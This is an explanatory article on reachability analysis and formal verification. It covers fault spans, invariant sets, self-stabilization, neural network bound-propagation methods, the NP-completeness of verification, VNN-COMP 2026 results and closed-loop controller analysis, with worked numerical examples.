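# Bounding the set of states an AI system can be driven into by faults or adversaries

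## What does it mean to bound the states a system can be driven into?

In computer science and control engineering, reachability analysis means working out which states a system can get into, given where it starts and what can disturb it. It grew out of model checking, a family of methods from the early 1980s for proving automatically that a digital system meets its requirements, and in the 1990s researchers extended it to systems whose state changes continuously. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) trace this history in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* and explain that simulation and testing can reveal bad behaviour for engineers to correct, but can't formally guarantee that a system is correct because nobody can run every scenario.

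Neural networks, which now control robots and vehicles, have made the problem harder. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) notes that they are hard to interpret, cope badly with unfamiliar settings, and can be fooled by hostile inputs. A safety proof for such a system usually covers some set of states, and it holds for the real system only while the system is in one of them.

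### States, disturbances and reachable sets

A state is everything about a system at one moment that determines how it can behave next. For a vehicle, it is the position, heading and speed, plus whatever the controller keeps in memory. For a neural network's stored weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes), it is the current value of every bit that holds them. For a conversation with a language model, it is at least the full text so far, and more if the model can use files and tools.

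A specification is the precise property that someone wants to prove. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while people are using it, and visit the break room at some point. Reachability analysis suits the "never" requirement best. It computes every state the robot can reach and checks that none of them puts the robot in the conference room while it is in use.

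A disturbance is any influence on the system that its controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error, a flipped bit or a hostile message. An analysis needs a stated list or range of disturbances, called a fault model if they are accidental and a threat model if they come from an opponent. The reachable set is all the states the system can get to from the given starting states under those disturbances.

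A system with a single number for its state is enough to show how this works. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At every step the controller halves the distance and the wind adds a push w:

x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| at most 1,

where x' is the next value of x. Suppose the car starts at the centre. After one step it can be anywhere in [−1, 1], after two steps anywhere in [−1.5, 1.5], after three anywhere in [−1.75, 1.75]. Every push loses half its effect at each later step, so the worst total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes as close to 2 as one likes and never gets there. The reachable set is every position strictly between −2 and 2.

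It is usually impossible to compute this set exactly for realistic systems. Althoff and colleagues point out that for many types of system, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in a finite number of steps for every case. Finite systems avoid this problem but can have too many states to search. In *Efficient Heuristics and Machine Learning Approach for Fault Characterization*, Garu and Nguyen (2026) study a program that colours the nodes of a network so that no two neighbours match. For only ten nodes, all connected to each other, they put the number of states on the order of 10⁹, which is too many for the exhaustive search they would like to run.

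So people work with approximations, and the direction of the error matters. An enclosure, or over-approximation, is a computed set that contains the whole reachable set. For the car, [−3, 3] is an enclosure. If the kerb is at 5, this proves that the car never hits it. But an enclosure can also give a false alarm. If the kerb is at 2.5, the enclosure overlaps it and the proof fails, even though the car is safe.

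An inner estimate errs the other way. It contains only states that somebody observed, so it can miss reachable ones. Suppose someone simulates the car with every value of w between −1 and 1 equally likely. For x to exceed 1.9, the latest push must be above 0.9, the one before it above 0.8, the one before that above 0.6, and so on back. That happens on fewer than one step in three thousand, so x will probably never exceed 1.9 in a simulation of a few hundred steps. An opponent who controls the wind can push x past 1.9 in five steps by setting w = 1 every time. Random samples can at best support a statistical claim about how often new runs leave the estimated set, and that claim applies only to the kind of wind simulated.

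The last term is the invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. For systems with disturbances, Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, require that every allowed disturbance take each state in the set to a state in the set, and that the whole set stay within the limits on the state. In the car example, halving [−2, 2] gives [−1, 1], and adding a push of up to 1 either way gives [−2, 2] again, so [−2, 2] is invariant. The interval [−1, 1] is not invariant, since a car at 1 can move to 1.5.

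No closed interval smaller than [−2, 2] is invariant, because a steady push of 1 brings the car arbitrarily close to 2 from any starting point. Wang and Axehill prove more generally that, for a linear system that faces bounded disturbances and would settle exponentially fast without them, the smallest closed invariant set is the limit of the sets of states the disturbances can drive the system to. An invariant set is useful because checking a single step is enough to show that the system will never leave it.

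### Closure and convergence

Research on fault-tolerant computing arrived at a similar picture. In *Closure and convergence*, Arora and Gouda (1993) define a system as tolerating a class of faults if it meets two conditions. The first is closure, which means that if a fault strikes while the system is in its legal set of states, the system moves to a state in a larger set and stays within that set for as long as faults continue. The second is convergence, which means that the system eventually returns to the legal set once faults stop.

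*Multitolerance in Distributed Reset* (Kulkarni and Arora, 1998) states the definition in a checkable form. It treats a fault as an action that changes the state, like the program's own actions. This covers crashes, lost or corrupted messages, timing errors and components that misbehave arbitrarily. The program tolerates the faults if the legal set L lies within a larger set T such that neither the program nor the faults can take the system out of T, and the program on its own eventually brings the system from any state in T back to L.

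The car satisfies this. Take T = [−2, 2] and let L be the positions within 0.1 of the centre. While the wind blows, the car stays in T. When the wind stops, the car's distance from the centre halves at every step, so five calm steps bring it from the edge of T into L.

The fault span is the set of states that a stated class of faults can drive a system into. Any T that passes the test must contain the whole fault span, so in reachability terms T is an enclosure of it. The designer has some freedom in choosing T, but the two conditions conflict. A small T makes convergence easier to prove because the program has fewer states to recover from, but a fault may well lead out of it. Enlarging T makes it easier to stay inside, but may add states from which the program never recovers.

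At the far end of that range, T is the set of all states. Closure then holds automatically, because no state lies outside T, and convergence has to hold from every state. A system with this property is self-stabilizing, and its designer never has to work out how far faults can push the variables in its model. But self-stabilization allows temporary errors, as Kulkarni and Arora illustrate with a program that resets a distributed system. A self-stabilizing version may report that a reset is complete when it isn't, as long as such errors eventually stop. A version with what they call masking tolerance never makes this error, but that is achievable only for milder faults, such as the crash and repair of single processes. It is impossible when faults can corrupt the state arbitrarily, because they may put the program directly into a state where the false report has already gone out.

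Neural networks also generally cannot self-stabilize on their own. If faults can set the weights to anything, the network can end up computing any function its architecture allows, and nothing inside it restores the trained function. An external mechanism has to detect the damage and reload the weights. The size of the fault span therefore matters for such systems.

### How large a fault span can be

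Intuition is a poor guide to the size of a fault span. *The Fault Span of Crash Failures* (Varghese and Jayaram, 2000) works out the fault span for node crashes, one of the most ordinary faults in networking. In its model, nodes exchange packets over links that can lose them, and there are no time limits on messages or computation. A node can crash at any time, after which it loses all memory and restarts from a fixed initial state. Because a crash only ever returns a node to a legal state, one might expect it to be fairly harmless.

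A series of crashes and losses can drive any such protocol into any possible global state. A global state is possible if each node is in a state that it could reach in some run, and each link holds a sequence of packets that could have travelled on it in some run. These runs can all be different, so two nodes may end up in states that make sense separately but would never occur together in a fault-free run.

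The proof depends on packets that are still in transit after the node that sent them has lost its record of them. For two nodes, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Crash the two nodes in turn, so that each responds to packets left over from before the other's crash. Every round gets one node to emit one more packet of some earlier run, until a link holds the complete sequence of packets from that run.
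2. Do the same for several runs at once. The link then holds their sequences one after another, and losing the unwanted packets leaves any sequence one likes.
3. Deliver these packets to freshly restarted nodes. Since a node's state depends only on what it has received since its restart, the right packets lead it to any state it could ever have been in.

Small changes in the fault model change which states crashes can produce. If links can reorder packets but never lose them, crashes can still drive any part of the network that contains no cycle into an arbitrary state, but they can't do this to every network as a whole. If links neither lose nor reorder packets, crashes can drive the nodes into any combination of states but can't control which packets are on the links. Varghese and Jayaram prove that these fault models differ by giving small protocols with a possible state that the weaker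 faults never produce.

They conclude that a designer must prepare for every state in the fault span. For crashes with lossy links, this means the protocol must essentially be self-stabilizing, or the assumptions must change. HDLC, a widely used protocol for sending data over a single link, does not handle all of these states and can fail in this setting. The repair is small, since earlier work had shown that one bit of crash-surviving memory at each node is enough for a reliable protocol of this kind.

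Varghese and Jayaram answer the objection that such an elaborate series of crashes would hardly ever happen by pointing out that almost nobody knows the probabilities needed to support it, and that shorter and likelier routes to the same states may exist. This seems right, although their theorem establishes only which states are reachable, not how often a network visits them. That frequency may be what an operator cares about most if the crashes are random, but a low frequency offers little reassurance if an opponent can cause them.

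### The two halves of a guarantee

A typical guarantee therefore has two parts: starting from any state in some set S, the system stays safe or recovers, and nothing drives it outside S. Engineers often prove the first part, which concerns the design, but they more often assume the second or check it on samples, because it depends on the world around the design. The guarantee fails if either part does, and the second is usually more likely to fail.

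In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that stabilizing systems are guaranteed to recover from every starting point only "as long as the environment is well-behaved". They then show how this condition can fail even without an attacker or a broken part.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' main example has a server that can answer 35 requests per time step, clients that send 30, and a component called the retrier that resends a request whenever four steps pass without an answer. Each component can recover by itself: the server clears its queue if fewer than 35 requests, including retries, arrive per step, and the retrier clears its list if answers come in faster than new requests. In the simulation, a mild surge in client demand causes a backlog that soon clears. A more severe surge fills the queue with retries. The server then spends its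 capacity on requests it has already answered, the waiting requests time out and produce more retries, and the backlog keeps growing long after demand has returned to 30. Both recovery arguments are still valid, but each component now breaks the condition the other needs to recover. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that the system recovers if the server handles original requests before retries.

For physical systems, the first step is to make an assumption about disturbances. In the standard formulation that Althoff and colleagues give, the disturbances are "assumed to belong to" a given set, and the rest is derived mathematically from there. They also describe a way to test the assumption, called reachset conformance checking, which ensures that the model's reachable set includes all the recorded behaviours of the real system. This detects a model that is too narrow for the recorded data,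 but a gust stronger than any in the recordings can still violate the assumption.

A bound can also depend on an assumption about timing. In *Automated Design of Self-Stabilization*, Farahat (2012) explicitly assumes that a protocol has enough time to stabilize before the next faults arrive. As an example of a network that did not stabilize, he describes the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Transient faults once put three incorrect sequence numbers into it, and it cycled among bad states until people repaired it by hand.

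Sometimes designers do prove the second half. Closure in Arora and Gouda's sense can be proved, and the invariance of [−2, 2] took one line to prove. But any such proof assumes a list of faults or a range of w, and no calculation inside the model can determine whether that list is complete.

Suppose somebody has proved that the car's controller recovers from every position in [−2, 2], but the wind turns out to push with a strength of up to 2 instead of 1. A car at 2 can now move to 3. Halving [−4, 4] and adding a push of up to 2 gives [−4, 4] again, and this is the new smallest closed invariant interval. The recovery proof is still correct, but it covers only half the width of the region the car may be in, so it no longer guarantees that the car will recover. In this simple case the car also recovers from the rest of the region, because its distance from the centre halves in calm air wherever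 it is. A car that loses grip beyond 3 would not recover from there, even though the old proof would hold for that car too.

A fixed limit makes the change more drastic. Suppose the car is safe only within 3 of the centre. With pushes of up to 1, every position in [−3, 3] is safe forever, because the worst next position is 2.5. With pushes of up to 2, no position is safe forever, because a steady push of 2 takes the car from the centre to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and eventually drives it past the limit from any other starting point too. The change happens at a push of 1.5, so a modest error in the assumed wind can determine whether the guarantee covers the whole lane or none of it.

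A better controller would help only up to a point. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) study linear systems whose controller sees the current state, has limited force and doesn't know the next disturbance. They derive formulas for a disturbance size above which no such controller can keep the state inside its target set. For systems that are unstable without control, that size depends largely on how fast deviations grow. The formulas give only sufficient conditions for failure, so smaller disturbances may also push the state out of the set. Trodden and colleagues also cite earlier work on attacks in which carefully chosen sequences of arbitrarily small disturbances forced a particular control scheme to break its limits.

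## How do tools enclose everything a neural network can output?

A neural network that runs once is one of the simplest systems to which reachability analysis applies. Its starting state is the input, a disturbance is any allowed change to that input, and the reachable set is every output that can result. Most of the networks in this section alternate two operations. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, and an activation function is then applied to each result separately. The most common activation function is ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because such a network stops after a fixed number of operations, its reachability problem is decidable, unlike that of many other systems. Computing the exact answer is therefore always possible, but it can take a great deal of computation.

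The most commonly checked property is robustness, which means that a correctly classified image keeps its classification when every pixel can change by up to a small amount ε. The network gives every class a score and picks the highest. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a tool encloses each score in an interval, and the network passes if the lower bound for the true class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. A network can be robust even if the intervals overlap, because the two extreme scores may come from different images, so it is better to bound the difference between two scores directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the general task as proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F is a function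 built from the network and a box is a range for each input.

### Intervals

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it adds the smallest possible values of the terms to get the lower bound and the largest to get the upper bound, so if a and b both lie in [0, 1], then 2a − 3b lies in [−3, 2]. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both bounds.

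A very small network shows what this method loses. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the size of x, so y is the absolute value of x and its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation computes a range of [0, 1] for each term and adds the two ranges to get [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method can't rule this out because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same input. If the specification requires y to stay below 1.5, the proof fails even though the network is safe.

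Building the same function with a different network doesn't always make interval bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no ReLU network computes the absolute value in a way that lets intervals give the exact range for every input interval. It also cites a result that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network comes as close to exact interval bounds as one likes. But *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some one-dimensional datasets of only three points, intervals can't prove a fully correct classification for any ReLU network.

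### Zonotopes and star sets

To get tighter bounds, a tool has to track how neurons vary together. A zonotope does this with a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a coefficient vary together. An affine layer turns one zonotope exactly into another, but a ReLU whose input may have either sign has to be approximated. The tool adds a new coefficient to cover the error.

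In the example, ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus half the absolute value of x, and the second term lies between 0 and 1/2. The tool can therefore write ReLU(x) as x/2 + 1/4 + e/4, where e is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. Similarly, ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4 + e'/4. Adding the two cancels the x terms and leaves 1/2 + e/4 + e'/4, which lies in [0, 1]. Here the zonotope gives the exact range, but in larger networks the errors usually build up.

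*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes an early zonotope tool, AI2, that could handle networks of up to 50,000 neurons. Zonotopes are still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two tools built on them, CORA and PyRAT, took part in the 2026 competition.

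A star set also has a centre, directions and coefficients, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain the coefficients, which makes an exact ReLU step possible. The tool cuts the set where the neuron's input is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the neuron's value to zero on the rest. In the example, it cuts [−1, 1] into [−1, 0], where y = −x, and [0, 1], where y = x. Both pieces give the output range [0, 1], which is again exact.

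Every cut can double the number of sets. Tran and Xiang point out that with exact methods of this kind, the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. For 300 neurons, the limit is 2³⁰⁰ sets, or about 10⁹⁰. Real cases produce far fewer, because many neurons keep the same sign over the whole input region and need no cut. Tools also delay exact computation as long as they can. NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, first searches for a counterexample, then tries approximate star sets, and computes exact ones only if those fail.

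### Linear bounds

The most successful tools now use linear bound propagation, which became widely known through a 2018 method called CROWN. It replaces every ReLU with two straight lines, one that never rises above the function and one that never falls below it. If the neuron's input v lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

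The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU's graph over this range. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns v, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Neither case needs an approximation, so only neurons whose input can have either sign, which researchers call unstable, introduce error.

In the example, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines, (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x), add up to 1, and the lower lines with α = 0 add up to 0. This gives the exact range, [0, 1], whereas intervals gave [0, 2].

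The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. With α = 1 for the first neuron and α = 0 for the second, the lower bound becomes x, which falls to −1. This bound is still valid but much looser. CROWN picks the slopes by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts them step by step to raise the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound still holds if this search stops early, though it may be looser.

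For a network with many layers, the calculation runs backwards. Li and colleagues describe it roughly as follows, for a lower bound on F.

1. Write F as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. Use the lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and the upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the formula of the affine layer before it, which gives a bound on F in terms of the previous ReLU layer.
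4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The smallest value of this linear expression over the box is easy to find, because each input takes its lower or upper end depending on the sign of its coefficient.

Step 2 requires the range [l, u] of every neuron. The tool can find each range by running the same procedure with that neuron in place of F. One backward pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient, the basic step in training a network, so the method runs well on graphics processors.

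*Verified SHAP* (2026) contrasts interval methods, which carry ranges from the inputs to the outputs, with linear methods, which carry a pair of linear functions from the outputs to the inputs. Those functions stay symbolic until the end, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel, as x did above.

Cancellation doesn't always remove the whole error. For example, a network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y are both in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The linear upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box of inputs, even with the tightest convex approximation that treats one neuron at a time.

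Approximating several neurons jointly can get past this limit, but it takes more computation. Bounding methods are still improving. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents one that outperforms strong verifiers that split the problem, without splitting it itself, at least on the paper's benchmarks.

### Splitting the problem

When a bound is too loose to settle the question, a tool can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the two usual ways to split a problem, which are dividing the input region and separating the positive and negative cases of an unstable neuron. The tool has a proof once it has verified every subproblem, and it can stop with a refutation as soon as it finds a counterexample in one of them.

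The max example shows how splitting the inputs differs from splitting on a neuron. If the tool cuts the square of inputs into four quarters, the worst bound falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Cutting each quarter into four again brings it to 1.125. Each round halves the excess over 1 but never removes it, so input splitting can prove that the output stays below 1.3 but not that it is at most 1. Splitting on the neuron proves the bound of 1 with two cases. If x − y is at least zero, the output is x, and otherwise it is y, and neither x nor y can exceed 1.

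Ordinary bound propagation ignores the constraint that a neuron split adds. Suppose the tool is handling the case where x − y is at least 0 and is computing a lower bound on x − y itself. Ordinary propagation covers the whole box, including points where x is smaller than y, and returns −1. β-CROWN fixes this by subtracting β(x − y) from the expression, for some β of at least 0. Since x − y is at least 0 in this case, the subtraction cannot raise the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the expression becomes 0, the exact minimum. The tool tunes β together with α to find the best bound.

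Repeated splitting produces a tree. In the neuron version that *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes, each branch fixes one more ReLU as active or inactive. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that this tree can grow exponentially, and that verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to slow the growth. The choice of split makes a large difference. For input splitting, a simple rule is to cut the box's longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound and cut the side with the largest product, although this does not always help.

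α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It first follows gradients to search for a counterexample, since one bad input is enough to disprove the property. If it finds none, it computes a single set of linear bounds. If those bounds don't prove the property, it branches, processing tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

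Integer programming offers another route to an exact answer. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, show how to write each ReLU as a few linear constraints and one switch. For a neuron with input v and output y, introduce a number s and a switch z that is either 0 or 1, and require

v = y − s, with 0 ≤ y ≤ M(1 − z) and 0 ≤ s ≤ Mz,

where M is at least as large as v can ever be in size. If z = 0, then s must be zero and y = v, so the neuron is active. If z = 1, then y must be zero. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switches. It needs a value of M for every neuron, which the bounding methods supply. α,β-CROWN uses this combination for some smaller networks.

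### Why exact verification is NP-complete

All of these exact methods can take exponential time, and there is good reason to think no algorithm will change this. Deciding whether some allowed input leads to a specified kind of output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a computer can check a "yes" answer quickly given the right hint, and a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

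A 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues first proposed the result, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in its proof and repaired them. The original argument for the first half was that one can guess a suitable input and run the network on it. It didn't explain why there should be a suitable input with a description short enough to write down in a reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active. Once these choices are fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time if there is one. The missing limit on the input's length then follows from a standard fact about linear programs.

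The second half shows that a network can encode a known hard problem, 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Adding up such terms for m clauses gives m exactly when all of them hold.

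Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would break the encoding. Sälzer and Lange rule these out by adding the term ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2) for every input a. This is the absolute value function from the earlier example, shifted right by 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when a is 0 or 1. The version in the 2017 proof allowed some other values. With this correction, the network reaches the specified output exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast verifier would also solve 3SAT fast.

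Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. However, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Simple enumeration can determine whether a network's output is ever positive, but it takes time exponential in the number of inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that this is essentially the best possible, under a standard assumption about how hard 3SAT is.

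A "yes" answer means that a bad input exists, and it is easy to check because the input itself is the evidence. A safety proof must establish the "no" answer. Nobody knows a general way to make such proofs short, and a branch-and-bound proof may have to list an enormous number of cases.

### What the tools can do in 2026

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so researchers need experiments to find out how tools perform on the networks people care about. The main comparison is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose seventh edition took place in July 2026. Its organisers ran thirteen tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances form a benchmark, and the organisers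 scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for some of the tools:

| Tool | Main method | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
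| Vibecheck | Mixture, with branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic solver with bounding | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances. An extended track added six benchmarks with 245 instances. α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points on that track, ahead of Vibecheck with 574. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

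SuperSimple is a useful baseline because its developer deliberately limited it to a gradient search for counterexamples followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of this gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but the results suggest that splitting matters much more for proving safety than for finding failures.

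A high number of solved instances doesn't mean that the networks are safe. The safeNLP benchmark uses two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that concerns medical questions to chatbots. Each sentence is represented as a list of 30 numbers, and a property holds if the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the rephrasings of one sentence. The two leading tools solved all 1,080 instances, and in 662 of them the property was false. A point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, so these failures may not all matter to users. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

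A high scaled score can also make a hard benchmark look easy. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances in the certified-training benchmark and still scored 100, because no other tool solved more.

### Why size alone says little

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and their size is a poor guide to how the tools fared:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
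|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| TLL (networks with a special lattice structure) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
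| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the LSNC-ReLU properties, even though that network was the smallest. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. No counterexample contradicted them, but no other tool proved nearly as many. Verifiers once took from seconds to days per property on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

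The number of neurons that are unstable over the input region matters more than the number of parameters. A stable ReLU is linear over that region, so it adds no error and needs no split. The properties in the VGG-16 result range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. A tiny change to one pixel may leave nearly all neurons stable, in which case the network behaves almost like a linear function, however many weights it has. Saying that a network of 138 million parameters was verified therefore means little without specifying which inputs could change and by how much.

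The number of inputs matters too. Cutting the input region into small boxes works well even for very large networks when they have only two inputs, as in the TLL benchmark. With 3,072 inputs, halving every side once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The Relusplitter benchmark shows most directly that the difficulty depends on how a network represents its function. Given a network and a property, it rewrites the network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. The two leading tools still solved all 120 instances, which include some of the original networks, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

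In certified training, developers compute an upper bound on the worst error that an allowed change could cause and train the network to reduce this bound. Baader and colleagues note that the leading methods use intervals for this, even though intervals give the loosest bounds, because tighter bounds make training harder. The network learns weights for which interval bounds are fairly tight, but it loses some ordinary accuracy.

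Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training to produce six image classifiers. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. In the table, standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the tool also proved that no allowed change alters the answer.

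| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
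| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, verification of the same CNN-7 design timed out about five times as often with an input change of 2/255 as with 8/255, even though the larger change gives a larger input region. This is probably because training for the larger change forces the network into a simpler form, which is easier to analyse but much less accurate.

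The timeouts, set at 1,000 seconds per image, also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For changes of 2/255, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, against 66.04% for the narrower one. But if all the properties that timed out were true, the wide network's figure would rise to 74.61% and the narrower network's to only 72.62%, so the wide network may be more robust.

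## What changes when the network acts again and again on a moving system?

Unlike an image classifier, which runs once, a network that drives a car acts repeatedly. It gives a command, the car moves, and the network then reads the new situation and gives the next command. The specification usually concerns the car. For example, its distance from the vehicle ahead must never fall below the safe distance. No single network output determines whether the car meets this specification, so a tool has to analyse the closed loop, in which each command affects the car's motion and the resulting situation affects the next command.

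### Enclosing one step after another

Most digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold their command constant between readings. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes how to analyze such a loop by alternating between the network and the physical system.

1. Take a set that contains every state the system can be in when the network reads it.
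2. Enclose every command the network can give for those states, using bound propagation or a similar method.
3. Enclose all the motion those commands can cause before the next reading.
4. Check this motion against the specification, and repeat with the set at the end of the interval.

The sets from step 3, joined end to end, form a flowpipe that covers every moment up to a time limit, including those between readings.

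*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short proof that repeating such steps is sound. If the current set contains every state the loop can be in, an enclosure of everything those states can lead to must contain every possible next state, and the same argument applies at each later step. A flowpipe that never touches the unsafe states therefore proves safety up to the time limit. If it touches them, the result is "unknown", because the enclosure may be too loose.

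*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test problem in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car that follows another. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The network gives a command every 0.1 seconds, so the analysis takes 50 rounds. All four tools in the 2026 competition took at most four seconds to prove that the gap stays above this limit.

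### How errors build up

Repetition makes small errors dangerous. Consider again the car in a windy lane, whose controller halves its distance x from the centre at every step. Written as a loop, this is

x' = x + u + w, with u = −0.5x and |w| at most 1.

Suppose a small network computes the command as u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x). If x lies in [−r, r], interval propagation finds that u lies in [−r/2, r/2], which is exact. But adding up the three ranges gives a bound of 1.5r + 1 on the size of x', because the intervals don't record that the car steers left whenever it is on the right. Starting from the centre, the bounds for the first four steps are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125. The true distance never exceeds 2, but the fourth bound is past a kerb at 5, so the proof fails.

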